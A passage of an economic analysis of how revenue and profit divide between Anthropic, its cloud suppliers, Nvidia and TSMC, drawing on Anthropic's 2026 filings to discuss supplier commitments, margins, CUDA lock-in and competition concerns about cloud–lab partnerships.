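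Anthropic did not say how much more the short-term contracts cost. A premium of only 13 percent would account for the whole operating loss. At that premium, the same computing power would have cost $4.43 billion on long contracts, and Anthropic would have broken even that quarter.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the computing power. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the October figures and the dates, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November figures.

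| Supplier | October filing ($bn) | November amendment ($bn) | Contract runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 114.5 | 121.3 | July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | 44.9 | May 2033 |
| Total | 269.4 | 276.2 | |

Spread evenly over the remaining years, the November minimums come to about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Including other purchases and leases, its commitments total about $895 billion. Some of these are easier to end. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can give notice to end them from early 2027.

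Anthropic's customers have made far fewer commitments. Usage-based charges brought in 80 percent of its first-half revenue, and many customers can reduce their usage or leave at any time. A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic before it hurt the cloud companies, unless Anthropic could no longer pay them.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic and resell Claude to their cloud customers. Each can earn money from renting computers to Anthropic, from its cut of Claude sales and from a rise in the value of its shares. According to Rijo, Amazon had more income from its Anthropic investment than from advertising in one quarter of 2026.

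When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that is also its customer, it is harder to say which part of the supply chain earned the profit. Suppose Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends that money renting Google's computers. Google records $10 billion of cloud revenue, but it has in effect exchanged computing power for shares. If the shares became worthless, Google would have provided the computing power for nothing.

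### Following $100 through the chain

Application makers' margins vary widely. In 2025 the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners reported that gross margins averaged about 25 percent at the fastest-growing AI startups it studied and about 60 percent at a steadier group. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, which include paying for access to AI models.

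Suppose an application maker receives $100 from a customer and pays Anthropic $60 for Claude. In the first half of 2026, 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue went on computing and infrastructure, which would be $33 here. If all of that goes to a cloud company, and $15 of it covers the cost of Nvidia equipment as it wears out, the money divides like this:

| Company | Receives | Keeps | Margin used |
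|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $100 | $40, before wages and other overheads | Assumed |
| Anthropic | $60 | −$2.55, or about $6 after adjustment | First half of 2026 |
| Cloud company | $33 | $11.55 | 35 percent, Amazon's cloud business, third quarter of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $15 | $9.45 | 63 percent, quarter to October 2025 |

The cloud company and Nvidia both make substantial operating profits in this example, while Anthropic makes a small loss. The figures come from different dates, so the table shows only rough proportions. Much of Anthropic's computing also runs on chips made by Google or Amazon instead of Nvidia.

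The cloud company's figure is the least certain, because Amazon's 35 percent covers its whole cloud business, including storage and databases. Renting out AI chips may be much less profitable. The Information reported in October 2025 that Oracle's gross margin on renting out Nvidia servers was about 14 percent. At that margin, the cloud company would keep only $4.62 of its $33, before overheads, and Nvidia would clearly earn the most from the sale.

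### How Nvidia gained its position

Nvidia first made graphics chips for video games. Drawing an image requires the same simple calculation for many points at once, and training an AI model also consists largely of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel. Nvidia's chips were therefore well suited to AI before the company designed any for it.

In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its chips for work other than graphics. Nvidia and outside researchers later wrote large libraries of CUDA code for common AI calculations. Programmers can now write a model in a general tool such as PyTorch, which also runs on other makers' chips, but to switch chips they often have to rewrite and retest the parts they tuned for Nvidia's. Nvidia's licence also restricts efforts to translate CUDA programs for rival chips.

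This switching cost deters small customers from leaving Nvidia more than it deters large ones. Suppose a rival's chips do the same work for 30 percent less. A startup that spends $1 million a year on Nvidia chips would save $300,000 a year by switching, so if rewriting its code cost $1 million, it would take more than three years to recover the money. A company that spends $10 billion a year would save $3 billion a year, so it would recover even a $500 million rewriting cost in two months.

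Nvidia strengthened its position in networking by buying Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for them. If Nvidia's chips are idle 20 percent of the time and a rival's are 20 percent faster but idle 40 percent of the time, the rival's chips do less work overall (1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, compared with 1 × 0.8 = 0.8). A rival therefore has to match the whole system, including the connections between chips.

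Nvidia also reserves scarce manufacturing capacity in advance. It designs chips but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them, and on a few other companies for the fast memory they need. By October 2025 Nvidia had committed to about $50 billion of future supplies. A smaller rival with an excellent design might have to wait for space in the same factories. The commitments are also risky, because Nvidia must pay for much of the supply even if demand falls.

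### The challenge from Google and Amazon

Nvidia's high prices give its largest customers a reason to design their own chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 73 percent, so a system it sells for $100 costs it about $27 to supply. If a cloud company can produce its own system for $50 that does three quarters as much work, it spends about $67 to get the work of a $100 Nvidia system. Designing a chip is expensive, so only companies that need huge numbers of chips save enough to justify it.

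Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon has developed a chip called Trainium. Outside companies can use both, as Anthropic does. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic has agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, measured by the electricity the equipment can draw. Zinner reports that Anthropic also expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for additional TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031.

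These deals are strong evidence that CUDA can't keep the largest customers if they have a cheaper alternative. But Anthropic still uses Nvidia's chips in the computing power it rents from SpaceX, for which it will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

Competition among chip designers may also benefit their suppliers. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and its operating margin was about 51 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If every successful AI chip needs TSMC's factories, TSMC controls a complementary asset that customers still depend on when they switch from Nvidia to another designer.

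### Rent, investment or shortage

Nvidia's past results suggest that it could stay in business with much less profit than it makes now. It kept designing and selling chips with an operating margin of about 37 percent in the year to January 2022 and 16 percent in the following year, when demand for gaming chips fell. Some of the increase since then is quasi-rent, a return on the money Nvidia spent developing CUDA for years before AI made it valuable. But a margin of 63 percent after current research spending seems too high for past investment alone to explain.

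The remaining profit could come from a lasting position or from a temporary shortage. In a shortage, high prices ration existing chips and encourage factories to make more, and prices fall once they do. Anthropic's accounts offer some evidence of a shortage. Short-term computing power cost more than long-term, and Anthropic said that cloud companies had sometimes refused to supply as much as it wanted. But suppliers may charge less on long contracts because they value a guaranteed customer, so we can't tell from the price gap how soon the shortage will end. A better test will be whether Nvidia's margin falls as the total supply of AI chips grows.

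Cloud companies appear to earn rent on their older services. In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns on cloud services well above their cost of capital. Customers find it expensive to move data and rewrite programs for another cloud. The evidence is weaker for AI, because Oracle's margin was low and AI chips can lose value quickly as better ones appear.

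Long contracts with AI companies reduce some of that risk. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) counts $630 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts, 70 percent of them non-cancellable. A supplier with such a contract needs a smaller profit to justify its investment because it doesn't have to find another customer next year, though it still takes the risk that Anthropic can't keep paying for a decade.

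Anthropic has shown little sign of earning lasting rent so far. It made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, and price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes its slower growth partly to a period when its models were weaker and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers respond that quickly to a better model, a company can keep a high margin only while its models are the best.

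Investors were nevertheless willing to pay for large future profits. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November (Anthropic 2026), above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) days earlier. Before the sale, Tully reported that the company was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. To justify paying $2 trillion, an investor who requires a 10 percent return and expects steady growth of 5 percent would need about $100 billion of income next year. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, so buyers at that price must have expected it to grow very quickly. If the future profits turn out to be rent, much of the gain will have gone to people who owned shares before the sale.

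### Renting computers or building data centres

Anthropic could keep more of the profit by owning more of its equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres and buy chips for some centres that other companies will run. Nolan says the company expects this dedicated capacity to replace expensive short-term contracts. This follows Teece's advice to own scarce assets, but Anthropic would bear the loss if the chips became obsolete or demand fell.

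Some suppliers lend Anthropic the money to use their products. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for equipment rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.09 billion after a year. Part of Broadcom's earnings is therefore a return on lending to a customer that might fail.

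### Are the partnerships efficient?

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in 2026 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs are an efficient division of labour. Anthropic's history supports him. It has expertise in building models, while Amazon and Google know how to build data centres and already sell software to large businesses. Without these partnerships, Anthropic would have had to raise far more money before it had any revenue, or sell itself to a larger company, leaving one fewer independent competitor.

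A cloud company that invests in a lab may also be more willing to build what the lab needs. Suppose Amazon spends $20 billion on buildings and chips that suit Anthropic better than anyone else. Anthropic could then demand a lower price, a problem economists call hold-up. A minimum payment from Anthropic protects Amazon against this. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion of further financing as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones, which gives both companies a reason to finish the work.

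Competition authorities worry that the same contracts could weaken rivals. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled staff, make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers, and give cloud companies confidential information that rivals lack. In 2024 France's competition authority raised a separate concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA.

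Minimum payments can discourage switching even when another supplier is cheaper. Suppose Anthropic must pay Amazon $10 billion this year and a new cloud company offers the same computing power for $8 billion. Switching would raise Anthropic's total bill to $18 billion, because it would still owe Amazon the $10 billion. The new company can compete only for work beyond the minimum. There may be enough of that work while Anthropic's needs are growing quickly, but there would be little if growth stopped.

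An AI lab can come to rely heavily on one partner, as OpenAI has on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes accounts in which OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, which is also an investor in OpenAI. Anthropic has spread its spending more widely, so a dispute with one cloud company would do it less damage.

Regulators have not blocked these partnerships. The CMA decided in 2024 that it had no grounds for a merger investigation of Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025. Those decisions concerned whether the deals counted as mergers under British law, so they don't settle whether the contracts restrict competition.

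When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its suppliers Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a TSMC company together bought another $26.0 billion worth. These shares carry almost no voting rights, which limits the suppliers' control over Anthropic. Google will still gain when Anthropic wins a customer from Gemini, because it owns Anthropic shares and sells Anthropic computing power. It therefore has less reason to cut Gemini's prices to win that customer back.
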